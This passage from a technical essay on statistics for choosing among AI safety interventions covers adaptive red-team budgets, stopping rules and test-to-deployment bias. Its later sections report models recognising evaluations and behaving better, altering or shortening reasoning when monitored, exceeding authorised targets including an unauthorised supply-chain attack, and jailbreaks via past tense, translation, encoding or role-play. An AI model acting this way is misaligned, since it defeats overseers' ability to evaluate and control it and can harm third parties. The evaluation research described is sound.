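where p_d is the posterior probability that d is the best. If three options have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, their shares are 49%, 40% and 11%. No option ever gets more than half of the round. The shares are the same as if the developer used Thompson sampling but never tested the same option twice in a row.

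For A, B and C, with a Beta(1, 19) prior on each, the figures are as follows.

| Option | Posterior mean harm rate | Chance of being the safest of the three | Share of the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.27% | 31% | 33% |
| B | 2.50% | 47% | 39% |
| C | 5.00% | 23% | 28% |

A has the lowest expected failure rate, but B is more likely to be the safest. B had no failures in twenty attempts, so its failure rate is probably very low, but the small chance that it is high raises its expected rate. The developer would deploy A today but spend the most new attempts on B.

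Kasy and Sautmann simulated the method with data from three experiments in development economics, each with 1,000 to 2,200 participants. The table shows the average regret of the final choice, in percentage points, when testing took place in ten rounds.

| Experiment | Equal division | Thompson sampling | Exploration sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of water disinfectant | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
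| Incentives for seasonal migration | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Price of malaria tablets | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Most of the benefit comes from adapting the allocation at all, and the two adaptive methods differ little at these sample sizes, despite the theory. In the disinfectant experiment, two rounds were enough to cut regret to 0.17 points, which is useful for a developer whose red-teamers cannot change plans every day.

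They also used the method in India to choose among six ways of phoning rice farmers, with 10,000 calls over 17 rounds. The approach that performed best, a morning call with a text message an hour before, received 3,931 of the calls, and the worst received 366. The top performer had a 75% posterior probability of being the best of the six.

Kasy and Sautmann also offer a proof that, in a long enough experiment, no method that gives half the tests to the best option does better than exploration sampling. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2024) cites later work that questions whether any method can be efficient for every set of rates when the length of the test is fixed in advance. The simulations therefore support exploration sampling better than the theorem does.

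### What a test of C is worth

Exploration sampling determines how to divide the budget among the options, but not how large the budget should be. To decide the size, the developer can calculate how much a planned test would lower the expected harm rate of the system it ends up deploying, which statisticians call the expected value of sample information.

Suppose the choice is between A, with a posterior mean of 2.27% (5/220, or 1/44), and C, which has a Beta(1, 19) prior. After k harmful outputs in m attempts, C's posterior mean is (1 + k)/(20 + m). The developer switches to C only if this is below 1/44. The best possible result is k = 0, and then

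1/(20 + m) < 1/44 only if m > 24

Up to 24 attempts on C are therefore worth nothing, because no result could change the choice. A method that assessed the value of each test separately would never start testing C.

With 100 attempts, C's posterior mean is 0.83% if no output is harmful and 1.67% if one is. Two harmful outputs raise it to 2.5%, and the developer keeps A. Under the prior, the chance of no harmful output is 19/119, or 16.0%, and the chance of exactly one is 13.5%. The expected reduction in the harm rate is

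16.0% × (2.27 − 0.83) + 13.5% × (2.27 − 1.67) ≈ 0.31 percentage points

The same calculation gives the other rows below. The last column assumes that the deployed system will face 100,000 attacks, that each harmful output costs $20 and that each test attempt costs $10.

| Attempts on C | Expected reduction (points) | Value minus cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | −$240 |
| 50 | 0.23 | $4,100 |
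| 100 | 0.31 | $5,200 |
| 150 | 0.34 | $5,400 |
| 200 | 0.36 | $5,300 |
| 500 | 0.40 | $3,100 |
| Unlimited | 0.43 | n/a |

The first 100 attempts provide nearly three-quarters of the value of knowing C perfectly. Beyond about 150, further attempts cost more than they save. The value of a test is proportional to the number of attacks the system will face, so if it will face only 1,000, spending $1,000 on 100 attempts would prevent about three harmful outputs, worth $62.

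The calculation also shows which options to test. Under the same prior, 100 more attempts on A would lower the expected harm rate by 0.13 points, since they might reveal that A is worse than B. The same number on B would lower it by 0.63 points, twice as much as on C, because B starts closer to A and its rate is still uncertain enough for the tests to change the choice. Splitting the attempts equally between B and C would lower it slightly more, by 0.65 points.

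### When tests cost different amounts

Attempts may cost more on one option than on another, for example if one option needs an extra model to run the filter. The developer can then subtract each plan's cost from its value. If each attempt on C costs $30 instead of $10, then 100 attempts are worth about $3,200 after costs, and 150 are worth only about $2,400.

A simpler rule applies when the aim is to measure the gap between two options as precisely as possible. If an attempt on option i costs c_i and its harm rate is p_i, the best number of attempts is proportional to

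√[p_i(1 − p_i)/c_i]

If two options have similar harm rates but cost $1 and $4 per attempt, the cheaper one should get twice as many attempts. A $1,000 budget then buys about 333 attempts on the cheaper option and 167 on the other, and the variance of the estimated gap between their harm rates is 10% lower than with 200 attempts on each.

Qin and Russo study a more general problem, in which testing costs can differ between options and the experimenter decides when to stop. For very large populations, they find that costs should affect only the share of tests that goes to the leading option. The rest should be split among the other options so that the evidence against each grows at the same rate. Their theory assumes that the benefit of deploying the best option far exceeds the cost of testing, which may not hold for a developer with a small product or nearly identical options.

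### Testing on live traffic

Some developers compare systems on real users, for example by sending 20% of traffic to C. A failure during the test then harms someone, so a longer test has a cost beyond the testing budget. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, study this "test-and-roll" design. The experimenter tests m of N people, half on each of two options, then gives the other N − m the option that did better. If the options differ by g, and e(m) is the probability of picking the worse one, the total regret is

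m × g/2 + (N − m) × g × e(m)

In a population of N, a test on N/3 provably has lower regret than any larger test, whatever the gap between the two options and however noisy the outcomes. The reason is easiest to see when the gap is tiny. Testing on m cases then lowers the chance of picking the worse option below one half by an amount proportional to √m, so the benefit of testing is proportional to (N − m)√m, which is largest at m = N/3. Larger gaps are easier to detect, so they call for smaller tests. A developer who expects 30,000 attacks before the next model replaces this one should therefore compare two options on at most 10,000 of them.

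The result does not carry over to three or more options. If the variances differ even slightly between options, no sample size can be ruled out. Harm rates of 2% and 4% have quite different variances, so a developer comparing several systems on live traffic gets no general limit on test size from this theory. Minimax regret does not settle the size either, because the minimax-regret size depends on the largest gap considered possible. In Kawato and Sakaguchi's example with 500 people, raising that gap from 1 to 10 cuts the recommended test from 100 people to 24.

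### When to stop

Developers can stop testing once the data show with high confidence which option is best, instead of fixing the number of tests in advance. In Qin and Russo's simulation of this kind of rule with six options, a method that chose at random among the options not in the lead needed about 13,000 tests on average. Top-two Thompson sampling, which mostly alternates between the leader and its most plausible rival, needed about 4,700 and used 88% of them on the two best options.

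Stopping at high confidence wastes tests when two options are nearly equal, because telling them apart takes many attempts and matters little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, use two other stopping rules in a system called PORTAL. It chooses among several versions of an image classifier, some of which adjust themselves to incoming images, and can pay for the correct labels of a few images. It stops when no possible result from the remaining labels could change the choice, as with 24 attempts on C. It also stops when the cost of another label, measured in accuracy, is at least U, an upper limit on what further labels could gain. On the harm-rate scale,

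U = the smaller of the leader's harm rate and Σ [√(d² + s²) − d]/2

The sum is over the other options. For each one, d is its estimated harm rate minus the leader's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference.

For A, B and C, this limit is too loose to be useful. B contributes 1.21 points and C 1.42, for a total above A's estimated harm rate of 2.27%. U is therefore 2.27 points, which tells a developer only that testing cannot remove more harm than A causes. Perfect knowledge of C alone is worth 0.43 points, less than a third of what C contributes to the sum. The formula uses only the average and the spread, and much of C's spread comes from the chance that it is far worse than A. That chance adds nothing to the value of testing C when the developer can keep A.

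Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, PORTAL reached 59.35% accuracy with 140 labels, while a rule that stopped at high confidence reached 59.39% with 393. Nearly all the saving came from stopping when no remaining label could change the choice. Removing the value limit made no difference at the main label price. Five extra labels after such a stop changed the choice 0.31% of the time and did not raise average accuracy.

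On two sets of corrupted images, PORTAL used over 90% fewer labels than another selection method and reached similar accuracy, but one fixed version of the classifier did slightly better than both without any labels. Stopping labeling early also depends on old results remaining valid. When Zhang and colleagues abruptly reversed which predictions were correct, the version of PORTAL that kept all its past evidence requested no new labels, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. Giving less weight to older results brought accuracy back to 68%.

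In PORTAL, a single image label tests all the classifiers, because it shows which of them were right. A developer choosing among output filters could do the same if the filters all read the same model's outputs, since one human verdict on an output shows which filters handled it correctly. As with shared prompts, only outputs on which the filters disagree help to compare them, so if two filters disagree on 150 of 10,000 outputs, labelling those 150 is enough to show which lets through more harm. Training variants do not offer this saving because each one writes its own outputs, although the developer can still give them the same prompts.

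Adaptive testing also affects how the developer reports the results. Under the Bayesian calculation, the total counts contain all the information about the harm rates, regardless of the order of the tests. But the exact upper bound on a harm rate assumes that the developer fixed the number of attempts beforehand.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers have tried adaptive methods on language models, mostly to find the most accurate one. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, built a method called PULSE on top of UCB-E, a standard method that repeatedly tests the model with the highest plausible score. PULSE also predicts how each model would answer questions it has not yet seen, using patterns in the results of older models. The predictions can be wrong, so each new answer also serves to correct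 them. Suppose a model has answered some of n questions and the method now tests it on one more, chosen at random. The estimate of its score is

(1/n) × [known scores + λ × predicted scores for the rest + (new score − λ × its prediction) × number of questions in the rest]

The last term removes the bias on average, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions. With the ideal λ, the variance falls to at most 1 − ρ² times its value without predictions, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

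The PULSE experiments used right-or-wrong scores for about 4,400 models on six benchmarks. PULSE learned patterns from the older half of the models and was tested on the newer half. The main comparisons used sets of 1,000 models in which the best two were 1 to 3 points apart, with 500 repetitions. To find the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E. A version of PULSE that treated predicted results as real ones did worse than UCB-E throughout. A developer who predicts an untested option's failures from those of earlier options should therefore check the predictions against real tests.

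*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents Select-LLM, a method for choosing which questions to have people annotate, whereas Tolochinsky and colleagues choose which model to test. After all the models have answered the questions, Select-LLM picks the question on which the likely best models disagree most, requests a reference answer, and updates the probability that each model is the best. In tests on 23 datasets with 156 models, it found the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest rival method on each dataset.

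A method that needs fewer annotations can still make larger mistakes. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Durmazkeser and colleagues compared methods at the budget where Select-LLM found the best model 70% of the time. In the worst 5% of runs, Select-LLM's choice scored at least 14.4% below the best model, compared with 2.0% to 2.6% for the other methods. A developer who cares about regret would prefer one of the others at that budget. Select-LLM also has no rule for when to stop annotating, and it assumes that the reference answers are reliable.

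In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) studied human evaluation, where each test is expensive. They replayed 37 translation competitions from 2023 to 2025, which averaged 15 models and 570 texts each and included 290,000 human scores in total. The table shows how well each method's ranking matched the full results, on a measure that gives the most weight to the top models and equals 1 for a perfect match.

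| Method | Texts in random order | Easiest texts first | Hardest texts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.928 |
| Drop the weakest models in stages | 0.949 | 0.749 | 0.948 |
| Test each model in proportion to 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.939 |

Dropping the weakest models in stages, which resembles sequential halving, did almost as well as the best method when the texts came in random order. But it did much worse than equal division when easy texts came first, because strong models went on to harder texts while weak ones were judged only on easy texts, which made the averages misleading. Estimating the difficulty of each text and adjusting the scores for it raised the staged method's result from 0.749 to 0.912.

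A red-team budget has the same problem if attacks become harder during testing. The options kept longest are tested on the hardest attacks, so their observed harm rates look too high compared with those of options dropped earlier. Running the attacks in random order avoids this. When they adjusted for difficulty, Zouhar and colleagues got their best results by starting with the texts that were hardest relative to the time they took to score, and the 1/rank method reached 0.962.

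### When the target is a rare harm

None of these experiments measured harmful outputs, and their savings may not carry over to a developer whose options fail 1% of the time. For a given gap in percentage points, options with low failure rates take fewer tests to compare because the counts vary less. But the gaps shrink along with the rates, which makes the options harder to compare. The table shows how many attempts on each option make the gap equal to one standard error, at which point the developer ranks two options correctly about 84% of the time.

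| Rates compared | Gap (points) | Attempts on each option |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 70% and 72% | 2 | 1,030 |
| Harm rates of 2% and 4% | 2 | 145 |
| Harm rates of 0.5% and 1% | 0.5 | 600 |
| Harm rates of 0.05% and 0.1% | 0.05 | 6,000 |

Adaptive methods also need early failures to learn from. In Kasy and Sautmann's disinfectant data, the options were on average 18 points worse than the best, so the first round was enough to identify the bad ones. With harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, the posterior probabilities still mostly reflect the prior after the first few hundred attempts. An option with a 0.5% harm rate needs about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one failure. Until then, equal division does almost as well as an adaptive method.

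A model making predictions like those in PULSE would also have fewer failures to learn from. At a 1% harm rate, 12,000 prompts produce about 120 failures, and those may share few features. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.3 with the real results, they would reduce variance by at most 9%, compared with 49% at a correlation of 0.7.

Concentrating human labels on cases where the options disagree may work better for measuring rare harms than for accuracy. Options that rarely fail also rarely disagree, so a developer with a cheap judge that catches most harmful outputs could reserve human labels for the few it flags. This saves money on labelling but not on generating outputs. The developer could also use harder attacks, which raise every option's harm rate and make differences between options easier to detect, but the option that does best against them may not be the safest in ordinary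 use.

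## When test results do not carry over to deployment

If the gap between two options in the tests differs from the gap after deployment, the comparison is biased, and extra attempts do nothing to remove the bias. Zhang and colleagues work out the cost for image classifiers, and their formula applies equally to two harm rates. It uses these symbols:

- Δ is the true gap, meaning how much lower the better option's harm rate is in real use. It is always positive.
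- b is the bias, meaning the gap that unlimited testing would show minus Δ.
- m is the number of attempts on each option.
- σ is the standard deviation of the difference between one result on each option, so the measured gap has a standard error of σ/√m.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The measured gap is approximately normal, with mean Δ + b and variance σ²/m. The developer deploys whichever option tested better, which is the worse one when the measured gap is negative. That happens with probability Φ(−√m(Δ + b)/σ), and the mistake costs Δ, so

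expected regret = Δ × Φ(−√m(Δ + b)/σ)

If the tests raise both harm rates by the same amount, b is zero and the comparison is sound. If b is positive, the tests exaggerate the better option's lead and make it easier to find. If b is negative, the tests shrink or reverse that lead and make the better option harder to find. The table shows expected regret in percentage points for a true gap of 2 points and a σ of 24 points, the value for separate samples at harm rates of 2% and 4%. The normal approximation is rough in the first row.

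| Attempts on each option | b = 0 | b = −1 point | b = −2 points | b = −3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A bias of −1 point halves the apparent gap, so 200 attempts are only as reliable as 50 would be without bias. A bias of −2 points cancels the gap, and the tests are no better than a coin toss. At −3 points the worse option looks better, and each extra attempt makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer. After 5,000 attempts on each option at that bias, the developer picks the worse one 99.8% of the time.

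Other ways of reducing noise can also increase regret when the test is biased. In an earlier example, running both options on the same prompts cut the standard error from 1.7 to 1.2 points. With 200 attempts and a bias of −3 points, that improvement would raise expected regret from 1.44 to 1.60. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about correlated errors, which make a representative comparison more precise but can reinforce a biased one. A narrow error bar does not protect against bias, because it reflects only sampling noise.

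### Test prompts and real use

Red-team prompts look very different from what users type. Kaur compared prompts from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity using word frequencies and sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by word frequencies and 0.19 by embeddings. Their similarity to the user queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. By a different measure of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries.

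A clean result puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for the mix of prompts in the test. Kaur points out that a system could pass the test and still fail most of the time after release if all the harm comes from a kind of prompt that is very rare in the test but very common in use.

The measurements support a weaker conclusion. They compare benchmark prompts with ordinary user queries, and designers of adversarial benchmarks want their prompts to look different from those. The useful comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

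Unusual prompts bias a comparison only if the options respond to them differently. For example, a retrained model might be good at refusing direct requests but poor at spotting disguised ones, while a filter handles both about equally well.

| | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Test (90% direct) | Real attacks (50% direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1% | 8% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Filter | 3% | 4% | 3.1% | 3.5% |

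The filter is 1 point safer than the retrained model in real use but 1.4 points worse on the test, so b is −2.4 points. The two are equally safe when a third of attacks are disguised. A developer who records results by type of attack therefore needs to know only whether the share of disguised attacks in real use is above or below a third, which is much easier to judge than the exact mix.

### Interventions tuned to known attacks

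Developers often train a model to resist the same attacks that they later use to test it. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular formulations of a request from avoiding the underlying harm, and cites published attacks that get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or wrapping it in role-play. A model that has learned to refuse only particular formulations does worse against a new attacker than on a familiar test.

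The resulting bias favours whichever option the developer tuned most closely to the test. If the developer trained A on the red team's attack families, A's 2% is too low, while B's result may be unbiased. If the developer built B by training a classifier on those attacks, the bias could favour B instead. The developer cannot tell which has happened from the counts alone, so it needs a record of how it built each option.

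OpenAI amended the system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to identify which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training. Those evaluations cannot have shaped the training directly, although they may resemble ones that did. OpenAI also warned in the amendment that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Models that recognise a test

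A model may behave better because it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the test prompts and never causes harm on those, then

measured harm rate = (1 − r) × harm rate in real use

Suppose two training variants have harm rates of 4% and 3% in real use. If the first recognises 40% of the tests and causes no harm on those, while the second recognises none, their measured harm rates will be 2.4% and 3%, and the developer will deploy the more harmful one.

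Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models. Anthropic also found that the model's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. Two variants from the same series could therefore differ in how often they recognise a test.

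Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so test awareness accounted for part of its lead, but suppressing it did not reverse the ranking. This kind of check is the most useful for a developer choosing between models because it directly estimates the bias in the comparison.

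Later models show more of this behaviour. Forkast reports that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That figure cannot be compared with Anthropic's 13% to show a trend, because the two come from different tests. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra directly with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and found more signs of evaluation awareness in the newer model.

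Evaluators check whether a model knows it is being tested partly by reading its written reasoning, and that evidence is getting weaker. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI tested whether models could alter their reasoning when instructed to. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, word fragments), GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning after learning that someone was monitoring it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on AISI's own pre-deployment testing. A model therefore probably recognises a test in at least as many samples as it mentions one.

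For the developer choosing among S, A and B, this is mainly a problem for A. Output filter B runs on the same underlying model as S, so test awareness should lower both measured rates by about the same proportion, without changing which is higher. Variant A is a different model, and retraining may have made it better at recognising tests.

### Different settings, different rankings

Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol,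 according to Financial Express.

The wording of the instructions may explain some of this, since the behaviour fell substantially when AISI told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many higher-severity flags as Sol. A developer choosing between these models should give most weight to the test that best matches the planned use, including how precisely operators will word their instructions.

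Even the order of the inputs can matter. Zhang and colleagues studied an adjustment to an image classifier that works well when the four kinds of picture in the PACS dataset arrive one kind at a time or mixed together. When they grouped the same images by what they depicted, the adjusted classifier's accuracy fell to 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unadjusted one.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tests this kind of reversal on a larger scale, comparing rules for groups of AI agents rather than models or filters. In each game, three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have up to three rounds to contribute enough to a common fund. If they fall short, a rule decides which agents to eliminate, as a stand-in for consequences such as throttling or shutdown. Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 funding targets to get 228 contexts, then ran five rules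 with each of seven models, for a total of 33,924 games. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated.

| Model | Nobody until the end, then everyone | One at random | One by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | **9%** |
| GPT-5.1 | **23%** | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | **0%** | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
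| GPT-4.1 mini | **0%** | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | **0%** | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | **0%** | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | **0%** | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

A developer who tested only Gemini 3 Pro would choose the rule that eliminates the richest agent. That rule is the worst of the five with Claude Haiku 4.5, where its regret is 58 points. A developer who tested any of the other six models would choose the rule that waits until the end, which has a regret of 32 points with Gemini 3 Pro.

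A company can test on the model that its agents will run, but if it keeps its rules when it replaces the model, it has to choose them without knowing which row will apply. If the seven rows are equally likely, waiting until the end has the lowest average regret, about 5 points. If the company chooses a single rule rather than randomising between rules, minimax regret favours eliminating one agent at random. The largest regret for that rule is 21 points, against 32 for waiting, although it is not the safest rule for any of the seven models.

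One part of the ranking did carry over, in that eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 contexts. A developer could therefore drop that option with some confidence.

Chen also shows how a short test can overstate how well a safeguard works. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the agents eliminated the poorest in 81% of games when the prompt said that the poorest would lose. Removing that sentence cut the figure to 22%, although the payoffs stayed the same. In three-round games, the same change cut it only from 87% to 65%, because the agents worked out the hidden rule from who had already been eliminated.

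These results come from a simple game in which the agents cannot communicate. Real deployments will produce different numbers, and Chen recommends that developers repeat the procedure in their own setting instead of relying on this ranking.

### Choosing when the bias has a limit

A developer may not know the size or direction of the bias but may be able to set an upper limit on its size. Let k be that limit, Y the measured gap in favour of one option, and s the standard error of Y. The true gap then lies within k of the gap that unlimited testing would show.

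As with untested options, every rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove this by supposing that one rule does beat another in this way. Whenever unlimited testing would show a gap smaller than k, either option could be the better one. If the supposedly superior rule deployed either option more often than its rival at such a gap, it would do worse in the states where the other option is better. The two rules must therefore deploy each option equally often at every such gap. With normally distributed data, this is possible only if they are the same rule, so neither can beat the other.

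When test results are unbiased, admissibility narrows the choice of decision rules. If the results are also normally distributed, a 1956 theorem shows that only rules that switch options at a fixed cutoff are admissible. When the results may be biased, even a rule that deploys whichever option failed more often in testing is admissible, because the bias might be large enough to make that option the better one. The developer therefore needs a stronger criterion than admissibility, but the worst-case rule again ignores the test results.

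Minimax regret does use the data, and what it recommends depends on how k compares with s:

if k ≤ 1.25s, deploy the option that tested better

if k > 1.25s, deploy that option with probability Φ(Y / √(2k²/π − s²))

The 1.25 is √(π/2), rounded. With k = 3 points and 200 shared prompts, which give s ≈ 1.2, always deploying the leader has a maximum regret of about 1.65 points. With 5,000 prompts, this rises to about 2.5 points. Randomising keeps it at k/2, or 1.5 points, in both cases. About 50 shared prompts are enough to reach 1.5 points, and only a lower k would reduce the maximum regret further.

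These results assumed normally distributed data, but red-team counts are not normally distributed. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) extends the results to other kinds of data in large samples. The usual large-sample approximation holds the bias fixed while the noise vanishes, which removes the trade-off between them. The paper instead shrinks both at the same rate. The bias does not really shrink as the sample grows, but this assumption gives a better approximation for a developer who has to worry about both.

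One of their applications is a trial in which some outcomes are contaminated and cannot be used. If the shares of contaminated outcomes on the two options are known to be p₁ and p₀, then

k = (p₁ + p₀)/2

### A bound for A and B

Suppose the developer tests A and B on the same 200 prompts and gets 4 harmful outputs with A and 8 with B. In 8 of the attempts with A and 4 of those with B, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and none of these 12 outputs was harmful. The developer treats these 12 attempts as contaminated, because the model might have behaved differently with a real user.

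The rates are 2% for A and 4% for B if all the contaminated attempts would have been harmless in real use, and 6% for both if all of them would have been harmful. A's true lead over B therefore lies between −2 points (6% for A, 4% for B) and +4 points (2% for A, 6% for B). The midpoint is 1 point, and k is 3 points, the average of the contaminated shares of 4% and 2%.

The paired standard error is about 1.2 points. Since 3 is more than 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5, the developer should randomise, with a probability of deploying A of

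Φ(1 / √(2 × 3²/π − 1.2²)) ≈ 69%

The rule that randomises least often gives 67%. It deploys an option outright once its lead passes a cutoff, here about 2.95 points. Below the cutoff, the probability of deploying the option rises linearly with its lead.

This bound is very cautious because it allows for a harm rate of 100% on the contaminated attempts. If the developer is confident that at most a fifth of them would have caused harm, A's rate is between 2% and 2.8% and B's is between 4% and 4.4%. Then k is 0.6 points, well under 1.5, and the developer should deploy A outright. The same is true for any ceiling on the contaminated attempts' harm rate up to about 50%.

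The bound also depends on identifying every contaminated attempt. If both models recognised 41% of the tests, as Apollo found for GPT-6 Astra, and the developer set no ceiling, k would be 41 points. A measured lead of 2 points would then give A a 52% chance of deployment. Without an assumption about how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test, the test provides very little information.

A Bayesian developer who thinks every value in the range is equally likely would deploy A in all of these cases, because the midpoint always favours A. That developer should ask whether the bias is equally likely to favour either option. If A's training used the red team's attacks, the bias is probably more likely to favour A.

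### Reducing the bias

A small unbiased sample can lead to a much better choice than a large biased one. In the table at the start of this section, 50 unbiased attempts on each option give an expected regret of 0.56 points, while 5,000 attempts with a bias of −3 points give a regret of 2 points.

Evaluators can get a better sample by holding back some families of attack while building the interventions and using them only for the final comparison. Kaur recommends reporting results on held-out families next to those on familiar ones, and having independent bodies keep private collections of test prompts, since models eventually master public ones. If A leads B by 2 points on familiar attacks and by half a point on held-out ones, the 1.5-point difference is a rough guide to the bias caused by tuning and a starting point for k.

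The argument for this is strong, but Kaur does not test whether held-out results predict harm in real use. A new attacker may also invent an attack unlike any of the families, so the estimate could be too low.

Developers can also draw test prompts from real traffic. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from production and from human red-teamers, and found that Astra responded more safely. Such requests are closer to real use than a public benchmark, although they come from users of earlier systems.

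Staged deployment gives the new option a small share of real traffic before it gets the rest. If A were 2 percentage points worse than the current system, exposing it to 50 real attacks would cause one extra harmful output on average.

The best evidence for checking an intervention in the deployment setting comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers. On one dataset, applying an adjustment to every batch of images lowered accuracy by 5.80 points. They then labelled three carefully chosen images in each batch and applied the adjustment only when it made fewer errors on them than the original classifier. Accuracy rose by 2.26 points. Applying the adjustment equally often but to random batches still lowered accuracy, so the gain came from using the labels to choose batches. On another dataset, the same kind of check reduced the loss from 11.26 points to 0.35.

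Safety interventions are harder to evaluate in deployment than image classifiers. An image's label shows at once whether a classifier was right, but harmful use may come to light only later, or never. Rare harms may not appear at all during a small first stage of deployment. Attackers also adapt after release, so early attacks may be easier to resist than later ones. Developers rely on monitors to catch misbehaving agents, which is difficult if a model can recognise monitoring and change its behaviour.

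Whatever the method, the result applies to the system as tested. Chen proposes that developers certify a rule for a particular context and model, and repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rule. The developer with A and B would therefore need a new comparison after changing the underlying model, even if the filter stayed the same.
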